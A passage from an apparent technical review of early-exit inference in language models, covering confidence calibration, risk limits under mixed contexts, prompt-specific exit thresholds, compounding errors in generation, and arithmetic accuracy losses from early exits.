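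They do not fully explain the early overconfidence. One possible reason is that their exits use the model's own output matrix, which ordinary training fits to the last layer's features. But two of the four models had extra training to make intermediate layers more useful and still showed the same pattern, so this mismatch is unlikely to be the only cause.

Exits with their own trained classifiers can behave differently. In *Beyond Greedy Exits*, the first three layers of a BERT-large model mostly gave both possible answers a probability of about 0.5, so a confidence threshold would have passed those examples to later layers. Confident mistakes became common at the fourth layer. He et al. also attribute premature exits in BERT-style models to overestimated certainty.

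Other layer-by-layer calibration figures for language models can be misleading about early exits. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports ECE by layer for English and other languages, but computes it from the probability that each layer assigns to the last layer's answer. An early exit might return a different answer, and its calibration on that answer could be better or worse.

### Results with mixed contexts

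The measured risk stayed within the limit for all models and tasks. At a 5% limit, the classification models ran 53% fewer layers on average than with the older treatment of negative losses, and T5-Large ran up to 81.8% fewer. These savings are relative to another early-exit method, not to the full model.

T5-Large discarded the context for 3.0% of questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of those with helpful ones. When it discarded a misleading passage, the answer without context was better than the early-exit answer in 71% of cases. Discarding the context is a useful safeguard, but the system rarely did so when the passage was misleading.

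The guarantee covers the average over a mixture of contexts. Suppose helpful context lowers the error rate by 10 points and harmful context raises it by 16. In an even mixture, the risk (the average increase in error) is 3%, which is within a 5% limit, but for people who supply harmful context it is 16%. If harmful context rises to 90% of the inputs, the overall risk becomes 13.4%. Wynn and colleagues found that the limit held for many different mixtures, but they chose each threshold on data with the same mixture as the test data. They also confirmed that the limit can fail for incorrect examples taken separately. They left the problem of a mismatch between calibration and test data to future work.

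### Thresholds for different kinds of prompt

A change in the kind of question can matter as much as damaged input. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) added an exit halfway through each of three language models without changing the models themselves. At each token, the model either uses the exit's prediction or runs the remaining layers.

Kaplan counted an early token as acceptable if it was among the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the full model's probability. For each kind of prompt, Kaplan then found the lowest threshold at which 90% of early tokens were acceptable. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers.

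| Prompts | Threshold needed | Tokens leaving early at that threshold | Tokens leaving early at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.30 | 96.4% | 50.4% |
| Extracting facts from a passage | 0.62 | 66.9% | 30.0% |
| Customer-service replies | 0.70 | 56.8% | 21.8% |
| Explanations in English | 0.89 | 21.8% | 9.1% |
| Explanations in a fixed format | 0.91 | 19.2% | 8.4% |
| Python code | 0.93 | 29.3% | 18.2% |
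| Explanations in Chinese | 0.98 | 7.6% | 7.6% |

A system that receives all seven kinds of prompt needs a threshold of 0.98 to meet the standard on each, which wastes computation on the easier ones. A system tuned only for customer service would use 0.70, which would be too low if its users started writing in Chinese. The English and Chinese prompts covered the same topics, so language probably explains most of the difference between them, although no native speaker checked the translations.

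The features also depended on the kind of prompt. In a smaller model, an exit trained only on prose chose an acceptable token 66% of the time on prose but 17% on code. Training one exit on prose, code and extraction together repaired most of this loss, giving 64% on prose and 61% on code, but no single threshold suited all prompts. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) found that thresholds for stopping written reasoning early also transferred only partly between benchmarks.

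### Shift caused by the model's own output

*CalexNet* treats early exits as a source of distribution shift because later exits receive only the inputs that did not stop at earlier ones. Text generation adds another source, since each token produced at an early exit becomes part of the input for the next prediction. A bad token therefore makes that input less like the exit's training text.

Kaplan measured this by making a 24-layer model generate every token from layer 12. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to the full model, rose from 1.70 to 178, and the text typically stayed coherent for only about eight tokens. If each token independently has a 70% chance of being acceptable, about half of all texts contain an unacceptable token within the first two. In practice, the chance that the next token is acceptable falls as the text gets worse.

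To test this explanation, Kaplan retrained the exit on 2,494 positions from its own degraded output, using the full model's choices as labels. Perplexity fell from 178 to 16.0, so unfamiliar text had caused much of the damage. But the output still stayed coherent for only about nine tokens, because the retrained exit still made mistakes and they continued to accumulate.

The system therefore needs to return to the full network when confidence is low. Running all the layers at fixed intervals gave a perplexity of 14.4 with half the computation of the full network, whereas running them when confidence fell below a threshold gave 3.2 with the same amount of computation. Confidence evidently still helped identify the tokens that needed more computation. However, returning to the full network does not remove earlier bad tokens from the text.

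The margin for error in setting the exit threshold can be small. When a 7-billion-parameter model extracted facts from passages, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.70 raised perplexity from 4.23 to 17.34. Many tokens could exit early on this kind of prompt, which might have made a low threshold seem safe.

### Fluent text with wrong answers

Even fluent output can hide serious errors. Kaplan gave three models sixty arithmetic problems, all of which they solved when they ran every layer.

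| Model | Full model | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 right | 10 right | 11 right |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 right | 12 right | 34 right |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 right | 28 right | 40 right |

Because the full models solved every problem, all of these errors came from early exits and their effects on later tokens. Raising the threshold helped the two larger models but barely helped the smallest one.

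At the threshold of 0.70, 87% of the 7-billion-parameter model's early tokens on arithmetic were acceptable, the highest share for any kind of prompt. A solution had about 200 tokens, perhaps five of which made up the answer. Getting all five wrong would lower the share of acceptable tokens by only 2.5 percentage points. A wrong digit can also count as acceptable, because several digits may be plausible under the full model.

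Calibrating the threshold on this measure can therefore make the problem worse. Calibration set the 1.5-billion-parameter model's arithmetic threshold to 0.30, although the model solved only 11 of the 60 problems at a threshold of 0.85.
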